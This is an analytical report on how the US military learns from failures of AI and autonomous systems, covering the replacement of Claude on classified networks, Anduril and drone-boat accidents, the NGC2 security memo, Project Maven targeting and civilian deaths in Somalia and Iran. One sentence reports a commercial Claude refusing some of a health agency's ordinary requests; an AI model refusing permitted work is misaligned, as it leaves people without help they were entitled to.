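Competition can also improve safety if the customer measures safety. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported Michael's view of two replacements for Claude. He said military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both", but he gave no error rates. If suppliers hear that customers care about popularity and speed, they will work on those. Warren asked what tests the Pentagon uses to compare the accuracy of different companies' models on the same task. If the Pentagon awarded contracts based on such tests, companies could win them if their models made fewer mistakes.

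### What a supplier can see on a classified network

The isolation that makes sabotage difficult also prevents a supplier from noticing failures. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. Nor can it repair a fault on its own, since a deployed model does not change until the government installs a new version. Cleared Anthropic engineers can work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gives them access and supervises them.

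A supplier can act on a problem once somebody reports it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. Refusals are easy to notice because the user gets no answer, but a wrong answer about a building is harder to notice because it may look exactly like a right one.

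Reports from classified networks also go through more intermediaries. The Pentagon uses Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, so a report may have to pass from an operator to the unit's technical staff, then to the platform company, and then to the model's developer. If half the reports are lost at each of these three hand-offs, one in eight reaches the people who can retrain the model. Engineers who need five reports to recognise a pattern would then have to wait for 40 failures on average, even if operators noticed and reported every one. Secrecy adds to the losses because someone has to remove classified details before an engineer without clearance can read the report.

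### Whether suppliers will admit faults

Suppliers also discover faults through their own tests and their millions of civilian users. Telling the Pentagon about these faults has become riskier now that several competitors have access to the same networks. A company that admits a serious fault might lose work to one of them within weeks that it could have kept by saying nothing. Reputation still gives suppliers a reason to disclose, because one caught hiding a dangerous fault could lose far more than a single contract.

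Other suppliers could draw different conclusions from Anthropic's experience. Government lawyers told the California court that none of the measures would have followed if the company had accepted the contract term. By that account, a supplier can warn about its model freely as long as it does not try to restrict its use. But in his memorandum, Michael also held public statements by Amodei and others against the company. A cautious supplier may decide to report faults only in private, where Congress and other agencies will not hear of them, or to describe a fault without recommending that anyone stop using the model.

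The Pentagon could remove much of this risk by requiring every supplier to report serious faults within a fixed time, including those it finds in commercial versions of the same model. No company would then lose business just for being more honest than its competitors. The penalty for hiding a fault would have to hurt a company much more than admitting the fault would.

### Replacing a model, and testing its replacement

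The removal of Claude shows that replacing a model can take about seven months even when the most senior officials want it gone. A memorandum of 6 March gave the department's offices 180 days, until early September, to stop using it. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Some of the military's most important work moved sooner. Michael said everything running on Palantir's software, including the Maven targeting system, had moved "months ago".

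In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed that replacing Anthropic's AI had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar and Michael both had reasons to describe the change as painless, and neither published error rates from before and after the change.

The next replacement should be quicker because alternatives are already running on the classified networks. Michael was right to call relying on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. If investigators find a dangerous fault in a targeting model, commanders are more likely to suspend it when they have a substitute.

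A second model can also help find faults. Suppose two models each mislabel one building in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. In a million pictures, the first model would make about 1,000 mistakes, and the second would repeat only about one of them. Analysts who checked every picture on which the models disagreed would look at about 2,000 pictures and catch nearly all the errors. But if the models had learned from similar data and shared half their mistakes, about 500 errors would go undetected because the models would agree on them.

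These benefits depend on testing the substitutes too. Testing eight models for 20 tasks each would take 160 evaluations. The Pentagon could cut this to 40 by choosing one main model and one reserve for each task. It would still have to repeat the tests whenever either model changed, because a reserve that nobody has tested recently may have a worse fault than the model it replaces.

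## Drones, boats and command software from new defence contractors

Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, is one of the young defence firms that promise to deliver in months what established contractors deliver in years. In 2025 several of its drones crashed, unmanned boats from other new firms collided in a Navy test, and an Army reviewer found serious security faults in a command system that Anduril was building. Most of these failures happened in trials, which is better than having them happen in combat.

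The money a trial saves and the harm it prevents depend on what people do with the result. Suppose a test destroys one $100,000 drone and reveals a fault that would make half of a planned order of 1,000 useless. Learning of the fault before signing would save the buyer $50 million, but that saving is lost if nobody records the result, the buyer does not believe it, or it stays inside another service.

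### Selling a product before anyone has asked for it

The new firms often build a product with investors' money and then look for a military buyer, instead of waiting for the government to write a requirement. Steckler reports that venture capital investment in defence technology rose from $7 billion a year a decade ago to nearly $50 billion in 2025. In *Opening Statement of Christian Brose* (2024), Anduril's strategy chief argued for newcomers, telling a House committee that the existing defence industry had "failed to keep pace".

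Buying without a written requirement is quick, but the buyer may overlook things the requirement would have covered. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes suppliers that offered federal agencies AI features nobody had requested. The agencies got new capabilities sooner, but a contract without terms on AI leaves them more exposed to rising costs and to models that lose accuracy over time.

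Flexible contracts speed up the process further. Congress allows the Pentagon to use "other transaction agreements", which are generally exempt from federal procurement rules. These agreements attract firms that worry about losing their intellectual property or having to set up special accounting systems for the government. But they do not automatically include the usual clauses for examining a contractor's costs, so officials have to decide which protections to add. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) describes a typical use, in which the Army divided about $15.5 million among three firms to fit self-driving software to infantry vehicles and give soldiers prototypes to try nine months later.

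The firms need working products to show investors as well as generals. According to Reuters, investors had valued the boat maker Saronic at $4 billion by August 2025, when federal records showed at least $20 million in revenue from prototype agreements. That valuation depends on future orders, so a successful demonstration matters a great deal to the company. A demonstration shows that a product can work, but finding out how often it fails takes much longer. The established contractor Northrop Grumman won the contract for its Fire Scout unmanned helicopter in 2012 and flew it a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and five years later decided to give it up.

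A fast programme can also succeed. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees and has no known venture capital, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. The company's engineers copied Iran's Shahed drone, which had already flown in large numbers in Ukraine and the Middle East, so they had fewer unknowns to test.

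Once a force depends on a supplier's software, the supplier can charge much more for it. GAO gives an example from the XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle for which the Army wants AI that improves targeting. The Army received proposals with licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in all. Over twenty years, the licences for each vehicle would have cost $6 million. The Army rejected them and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. Refusing would have been much harder if it had already built the fleet around that software, and the supplier could then also have charged for the data needed to explain a fault.

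### Replicator and the group that replaced it

In August 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, a Pentagon plan to counter China by fielding "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing them. By the deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is secret.

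People involved in Replicator judge it more favourably. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) quotes a former director who said the goal was on track when he left a few months earlier. Supporters credit the programme with changing how the Pentagon buys new technology, and officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. Those contracts may lead to deliveries, but the target was to have the drones in soldiers' hands. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, also counted hundreds of drones and found that technical problems persisted and costs were unclear.

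Most of the drones that Replicator did deliver toward its target were Switchblades, flying bombs that cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The Switchblade had already underperformed in Ukraine, in the kind of war Replicator was supposed to prepare for. Steckler writes that limited early testing had left it unprepared for the heavy jamming there.

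Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy. The deputy secretary of defence, Kathleen Hicks, had funded it from the services' existing budgets to avoid creating "new bureaucracy". But the services insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. One office managed the Switchblade as an aircraft and another as a munition. Units also received the new systems without guidance on how to fight with them.

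In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and moved its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is part of US Special Operations Command, according to The Washington Times. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the group started with $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon has since requested $54 billion, about 240 times as much. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2026), a senator said the group would lead on larger attack drones, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, handles small ones.

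The Pentagon has corrected some of what went wrong. The group has its own budget and a permanent home, which Replicator lacked. The Pentagon has also put individual executives in charge of whole families of weapons, so that two offices no longer share responsibility for one drone. Drone Dominance compares competing products on the same tasks before awarding contracts, which produces a written result that buyers can hardly ignore. A Ukrainian drone, offered with a British partner, won the first phase with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

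Spending more does not show whether a drone works under jamming, and Steckler warns that it could pressure the Pentagon to "rush to failure" by buying immature technology. A bad choice at Replicator's scale meant hundreds of disappointing drones, but a similar mistake with a $54 billion budget could affect many thousands.

### Drone boats that stopped, collided and accelerated

The US Navy wants boats that can move in swarms without human command. This is more ambitious than Ukraine's successful sea drones, which operators mostly steer by remote control. Three reported failures in 2025 show how hard it is:

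- In May, more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software shut down during a test and became a hazard to other vessels. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* explains that they had stopped automatically because they were not following their instructions.
- In a test some weeks before the July accident, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.
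- In July, a boat stalled off California during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best unmanned vessels. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the two boats and its rival BlackSea the other.

Stopping automatically was probably the safest thing the boats could do in May, although a dozen stationary boats are dangerous in a crowded exercise. The other two accidents are more worrying. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Each company could have tested its own product thoroughly and still missed such a fault. An investigator needs records from several firms, some of them competitors, to explain it.

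Within weeks, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the autonomy software. The Navy's procurement office for drone boats came under review, and the deputy secretary of defence questioned officers about whether their boats were worth the money. The Pentagon did not answer Reuters' questions about the causes, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause keeps the software out of further tests under that contract, but it gives other users of similar software no information about what to look for.

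The Navy's procurement office had been much more open about success than about accidents. In an April LinkedIn post, it called a demonstration of the software controlling BlackSea's boats "a major step forward". The Navy declined to comment on the accidents, and the public learned about the July collision from videos obtained by Reuters. Congress approved almost $5 billion for unmanned vessels that month. Members who relied on public announcements would not have known about the accidents.

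### Anduril's failures and its defence of them

Reuters and The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) published investigations of Anduril within a day of each other in November 2025. Besides the boats that stopped in May, the reported failures include the following:

| Date | Product | Failure | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2022 | Ghost reconnaissance drone | Struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation | War in Ukraine |
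| Until 2024 | Altius attack drone | Lost communication and missed targets | War in Ukraine |
| January 2025 | Ghost X drone | Crashed | Army training in Germany |
| Summer 2025 | Counter-drone system | Crashed and started a 22-acre fire | Test at an airport |
| November 2025 | Altius drone | Two crashes, one of them a dive of 8,000 feet | Air Force tests in Florida |

According to Sherwood News, Anduril answered that it works by "moving fast, testing constantly, failing often" and refining the product. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that the company called the failures isolated incidents among thousands of tests a year and accused its critics of using facts selectively. Hart, who wrote a book with Palantir's technology chief, argues that an explosion on a test range is better than one on a battlefield, and that testing to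 failure helped America build better weapons during the Cold War.

The crashes in Florida are defensible, because a company that never failed a test would probably be running tests that were too easy. Established contractors fail tests too. Lockheed Martin's THAAD missile defence system failed tests for years, and the company told Congress that the causes were rushed development and poor quality control. THAAD nevertheless entered service and is now important to American forces in the Middle East.

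Anduril's figure of thousands of tests is little help in judging any one product, though. Two crashes in 500 Altius flights would be a much better record than two in five, and a buyer also needs to know how many of those flights faced jamming. Cushman (2025), in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight*, reports that the company's unmanned jet flew 556 days after development began. That speed is an achievement, but a first flight provides almost no evidence about reliability.

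The defence is weakest for Ukraine, where soldiers found the faults during a war. The country's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril disputes the impression this gives, and its founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that the drones had destroyed Russian targets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Both accounts could be true if the drones worked well in some places but badly where jamming was heavy.

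Other governments kept buying Anduril's drones. DroneXL (2025) reports that Britain announced a £30 million contract in March 2025 to send more Altius drones to Ukraine's navy. Taiwan's army told Reuters that it had received 131 Anduril drones that year, but declined to comment on how they performed. These buyers may have received an improved version or tested the drones themselves. Taiwan has the most reason to ask what happened in Ukraine, since a Chinese invasion force would also try to jam its drones.

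The Ghost X crash shows why users should help decide whether a fault has been fixed. Anduril attributed the crash to a rotor malfunction and said it had solved the problem, but Major Geoffrey Carmichael of the Army's 10th Mountain Division noted that the drone still needed better power management in extreme cold. Even if the rotor repair worked, soldiers flying the drone in winter also need the battery to last.

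### The Army's command software and its security memo

The U.S. Army has long used separate computer systems for artillery, supplies and airspace. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to combine their data so that commanders can decide faster. On 18 July 2025, the Army announced a prototype agreement with a team led by Anduril (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Defense News (2025) gives the value as $100 million over 11 months and names Palantir among the partners. The head of Army Futures Command said the deal rested on "shared purpose, speed, and trust".

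Seven weeks later, on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, described its security in an internal memo. Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) sets out the main findings:

- Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, regardless of security clearance or need.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
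- The team had installed outside companies' applications that had not passed an Army security assessment. One contained 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessing.

Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access undetected, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". The missing log also made it harder to learn from errors, because if a wrong coordinate had reached a gun crew, investigators could not have traced which user had entered or changed it.

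Soldiers were nevertheless testing the prototype with live artillery by 16 September. Anduril says they fired 26 missions with howitzers at Fort Carson in Colorado, and that crews using its software fired within seconds while those on the old system struggled with delays. The security risk was smaller on an American training range than it would be near an enemy, so continuing was defensible. But testing how quickly crews can fire does not show whether anyone logged into the system can read secret files.

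The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told reporters that staff had resolved most of the faults within days or weeks and that one application still needed work, according to Particle News' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. If Garciga is right, the Army corrected most faults less than a month after the warning, whereas the Navy took about eight months after losing the Thresher to issue its submarine safety criteria. However, the Army has published no repeat assessment, and Garciga's office has an interest in showing that its process works.

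The process does seem to have worked in one important respect. Chiulli worked for the chief information officer, while a separate programme office ran the prototype, so Chiulli could write a blunt assessment without being responsible for the schedule. The Army recorded the result and, by its own account, acted on it before sending the software to more units. The public learned of the assessment only because someone gave the memo to Breaking Defense, which first reported it in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

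A second field test followed in October, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). Two divisions then tried the system in a series of exercises. The largest took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, where a whole division used it in intense heat against troops playing the enemy. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) reports that the exercise ended the ten-month prototyping effort and that the system is "ready to scale". I Corps headquarters was due to receive it later in 2026.

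Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division, was more measured, calling the system "functional but not optimized". He said his soldiers would spend the next year refining how they use it and sharing what they learn. In its announcement, the Army says NGC2 lets soldiers attack more targets in less time, but it gives no error rates and does not mention the security faults of 2025. The exercises are good evidence that a division can operate the software, but much weaker evidence that it is secure against enemy intrusion.

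NGC2 will also become harder to keep secure. More than 60 companies now contribute to it, and the Army plans to keep adding and dropping suppliers. If each company released one update a month, reviewers would have about 720 to assess in a year. The memo's most detailed complaint was about applications that had skipped assessment, so publishing the size of the Army's review backlog would be useful.

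### Which of Steckler's eight bottlenecks also slow learning

Steckler sorts the obstacles to wider use of autonomous drones into eight groups. The paper is mainly about adoption, and the last column of the table extends it to learning.

| Bottleneck | How it slows wider use | Effect on learning from failure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry enough computing power for the best models | Moderate: battlefield data is scarce, and fixing one fault may create another |
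| Cultural inertia | Leaders prefer familiar aircraft | Severe: officers gain by reporting success |
| Bureaucratic processes | Purchases pass through many offices | Severe when no office is responsible for the whole system |
| Political obstacles | Budgets arrive late and lawmakers protect old programmes | Moderate: failing programmes survive because they provide jobs |
| Industrial challenges | Parts and labour are expensive | Small, although units with few drones cannot afford to crash them |
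| Testing and evaluation | Realistic trials take time and money | Helpful: trials reveal faults before combat does |
| Integration complexities | Units lack doctrine, training and spare parts | Severe: untrained crews cannot tell a fault from misuse |
| Oversight constraints | People have to approve flights and strikes | Mostly helpful: the person approving may notice an error |

Removing an obstacle to buying can make it harder for armed forces to learn from failures. More money and factories would help with buying and do little harm to learning. Holding fewer trials and requiring fewer approvals would also put drones into use sooner, but it would remove chances to find faults, and the Pentagon has already cut its independent testing office.

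Even a well-run correction can fail to fix a technical fault. Steckler cites researchers who trained self-driving vehicles on crash data to make them safer, but the vehicles learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often. A team that tested only for the original fault would have judged the training a success.

The clearest example of a cultural bottleneck predates the new contractors. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones under a single command. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather the Apache could handle, and helicopter crews were too busy to deal with its technical problems. Units soon left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. The Army kept the programme going until 2025 anyway, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

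Steckler served in one of the squadrons, so this is a participant's account, but a company commander interviewed for the paper confirmed that his unit had chosen not to use the drones because it had better ones. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. The soldiers had noticed the failure and could explain it, but they had no good way to report it to anyone who could stop the programme, and their superiors were rewarding them for persisting.

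Integration problems can also keep a good fix from reaching users. In 2024, while the Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthis, a warship captain postponed an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. He may have been wise, since a new fault in battle could have been worse than an old one his crew understood. Seeing the update's test results and getting training on what had changed would have helped him decide.

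Steckler recommends letting service members report failing systems anonymously, and setting aside time in officers' courses for people with field experience to assess new equipment. Anonymous reports would help most with faults that many units share, because commanders could not easily identify the source. A report about a prototype that only one company of soldiers is testing would be much easier to trace. The Army would also have to stop holding honest reports of failure against the units that send them.

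## Project Maven from image recognition to mass targeting

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 with software that looked for people and vehicles in drone video. Its first users, American special operations troops in Somalia, found the software useless and disconnected it. In 2026 Maven helped American forces strike about 1,000 targets in Iran in one day. Since 2017 the programme has corrected many faults that bothered its users, but there is little sign that it has learned from harm to civilians.

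The name "Maven" refers to both a set of computer-vision models that detect objects in images and the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. The platform combines those detections with other intelligence and helps staff plan strikes.

### From sensor data to a strike

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by researchers at a Washington think tank, describes the platform from Pentagon demonstrations and Palantir's own documents. A strike goes through roughly these steps:

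1. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals supply data. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts can confirm or reject the label.
3. A user selects a detection, compares it with other intelligence on the same map, and proposes it as a target.
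4. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one.
5. A commander decides whether to attack, and the order goes out through the same system.
6. Sensors show the result.

People can stop a mistake at steps 2 to 5, but their role is shrinking. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book *Project Maven* is the main source on the programme's history. Manson found that people had taken part at six points in the decision cycle, and that computers were replacing them at three of these when she reported in 2023 and 2024. Commanders kept the final decision, but they can judge only the information that the earlier steps pass on. One officer told Manson, "Accept. Accept. Accept," describing how he agreed with the algorithm in rapid succession.

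In late 2024 the platform gained a large language model, Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, and have it rank them by importance. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifts and summarises intelligence reports, and that people still direct the targeting. Both descriptions may be right. Even when a person chooses the target, a summary that omits a report of nearby civilians can affect that choice.

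### What the first users taught

The Pentagon started Maven because its drones filmed far more than its staff could watch. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, Manson gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. She says that senior officials also wanted to prepare for a possible war with China. The deputy secretary of defence approved the project in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

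The team met the deadline. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The early models labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book. The models also processed each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered on and off and distracted the analysts.

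After the operators disconnected the software, the Maven team sent someone who understood their work to sit with them. Together they adjusted the display, for example by marking a person with a box instead of a solid blob that could hide a weapon. During a later raid, the software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every analyst had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

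This was a fairly good example of learning from failure. The users could see the fault on their screens and were free to reject the product, and when they did, the developers went to find out why. Something similar happened in 2022, when the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help Ukraine. The models performed poorly with snow and tanks, so the corps collected more satellite images and had suppliers retrain the models overnight. On its busiest day, the corps passed the Ukrainians 267 possible targets.

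The programme took much longer to correct its contracts. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's computer vision in 2022, told GAO that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. As a result, it could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliverables its development method depended on. A supplier whose model was wrong half the time would not necessarily have broken its contract. Later contracts set clearer requirements, and the programme now gives several suppliers small contracts to test their products before it commits to a larger one. But officials were still adding performance metrics when GAO spoke to them, more than seven years after Maven began.

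### From one base to every command

Google was an important early supplier to Maven, but after its employees protested in 2018, it decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019. Maven kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by another company, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Meanwhile, Palantir had built the platform that Google never delivered.

Adoption sped up after Maven's use in Ukraine. NATO bought its own version in spring 2025. The American system reportedly had more than 20,000 users that May, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 users a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports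 that all combatant commands use it and that it has replaced six to ten older systems.

A single platform makes it easier to spread a correction because one update can reach every command, but an update can also spread a new fault just as widely, with fewer separate systems left to check it against.

### The case for Maven

The best evidence in Maven's favour concerns speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software halved the time spent gathering, they would have about 17 times as much time for analysis, unless commanders used the time saved to strike more targets.

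There is less evidence that Maven improves precision. In one case, just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. A member of the Maven team argued that AI could have prevented the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, though Maven played no part in that strike. These examples show that the software can help protect civilians, but not how often it does so or misleads its users.

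### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Shabibi published an analysis of strikes in Somalia with the Intercept and Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. It compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Airwars compiles its Somalia records from sources including American and Somali news media, military statements, answers to freedom of information requests and Somali Twitter, according to *Back Again* (2023). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows, and the last row follows from them.

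| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

More frequent bombing accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore explains about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike explains the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

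The figures do not show that Maven caused any of this. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes could have increased both the bombing and the harm without any AI. The operators also disconnected the early software, so it probably played no part in some of the 153 strikes. Airwars may also have fuller records for the later years, since it released its Somalia data only in 2020 and had to reconstruct older strikes.

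In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version published in the Intercept, Shabibi draws a more modest conclusion that is easier to defend, which is that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. To offset the extra strikes, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58%, but that rate rose. Better software could still have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused others. The Pentagon could investigate this by comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that did not, but it rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

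The military's own count of civilian deaths was far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia: a woman and a child killed in April 2018. A Pentagon inquiry into that strike found that the forces had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). No public evidence links the strike to Maven. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. Outside monitors now have even less official information to compare with their own.

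### Two strikes and the missing record of AI use

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home. He lost an arm, and his two friends died.

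Maven had correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the mistake was in deciding who was inside, and the commander may have had other reasons for that decision. A test of vehicle detection would have counted the result as a success. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Manson's book first revealed Maven's part in the strike in 2026, so for more than six years outsiders had no reason to ask whether the software or its display had contributed.

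A later case suggests that the military itself may be unable to tell whether AI helped to identify a particular target. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told the investigators there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

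Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. An investigator who does not know whether AI was involved cannot tell the developers what to fix. Recording AI's involvement should be feasible, because the geospatial agency already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI, and supporters told Manson that the platform tags every piece of data so that reviewers can trace it.

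### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

Israel's war in Gaza was a public warning about high-volume targeting well before 2026. In 2024, Israeli journalists reported that the military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and other armed groups, and that the system had at one stage marked 37,000 people. One intelligence source said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". At that pace, a single officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but other armed forces could have learned from it to measure how long their own reviewers spend on each target.

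The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. CENTCOM said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that the command used Claude within Maven to generate and prioritise roughly that many targets. By 11 March the total had passed 5,500, according to CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. On 8 April the White House said the campaign had hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days and called all of them legitimate military targets, although a strike on the first day had hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people.

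Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, repeated the 13,000 figure in May and said the operation had used Maven "across the entire battle space" (Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). Some accounts describe this as 13,000 strikes, but the figure counts targets, and one target can need several strikes. The figures also don't show how many targets the software found, since officers may have chosen many of them before the war. Manson cautions that the pace of the first day was not necessarily due to AI.

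Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions. How long they have for each decision depends on the number of reviewers, which CENTCOM has not published. If 20 people, the number in the exercises, worked for 24 hours, they could give each of 1,000 targets about 29 minutes of one person's attention. A former head of the geospatial agency said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. At that rate, the same 20 people could give each target 72 seconds. Manson argues that to judge whether the checks were adequate, the public would need to know how long each decision took and how many independent sources confirmed each target.

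Stanley argued that people and machines could reduce errors by checking each other. That can prevent some mistakes before a strike, but the military's reviews of civilian harm are far too slow to correct the rest during a campaign like the one in Iran. Al-Rawi's family waited almost a year for a letter of condolence, while that campaign covered 13,000 targets in less than six weeks.

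## The Minab school strike and the changes that followed

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American campaign against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. An American military database still listed the building as part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), although it had been a school for about ten years. An American intelligence analyst had noticed the change in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the database.

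The Pentagon has held back its own inquiry, so the public knows about these errors mainly from officials who spoke to journalists.

### The strike and the death toll

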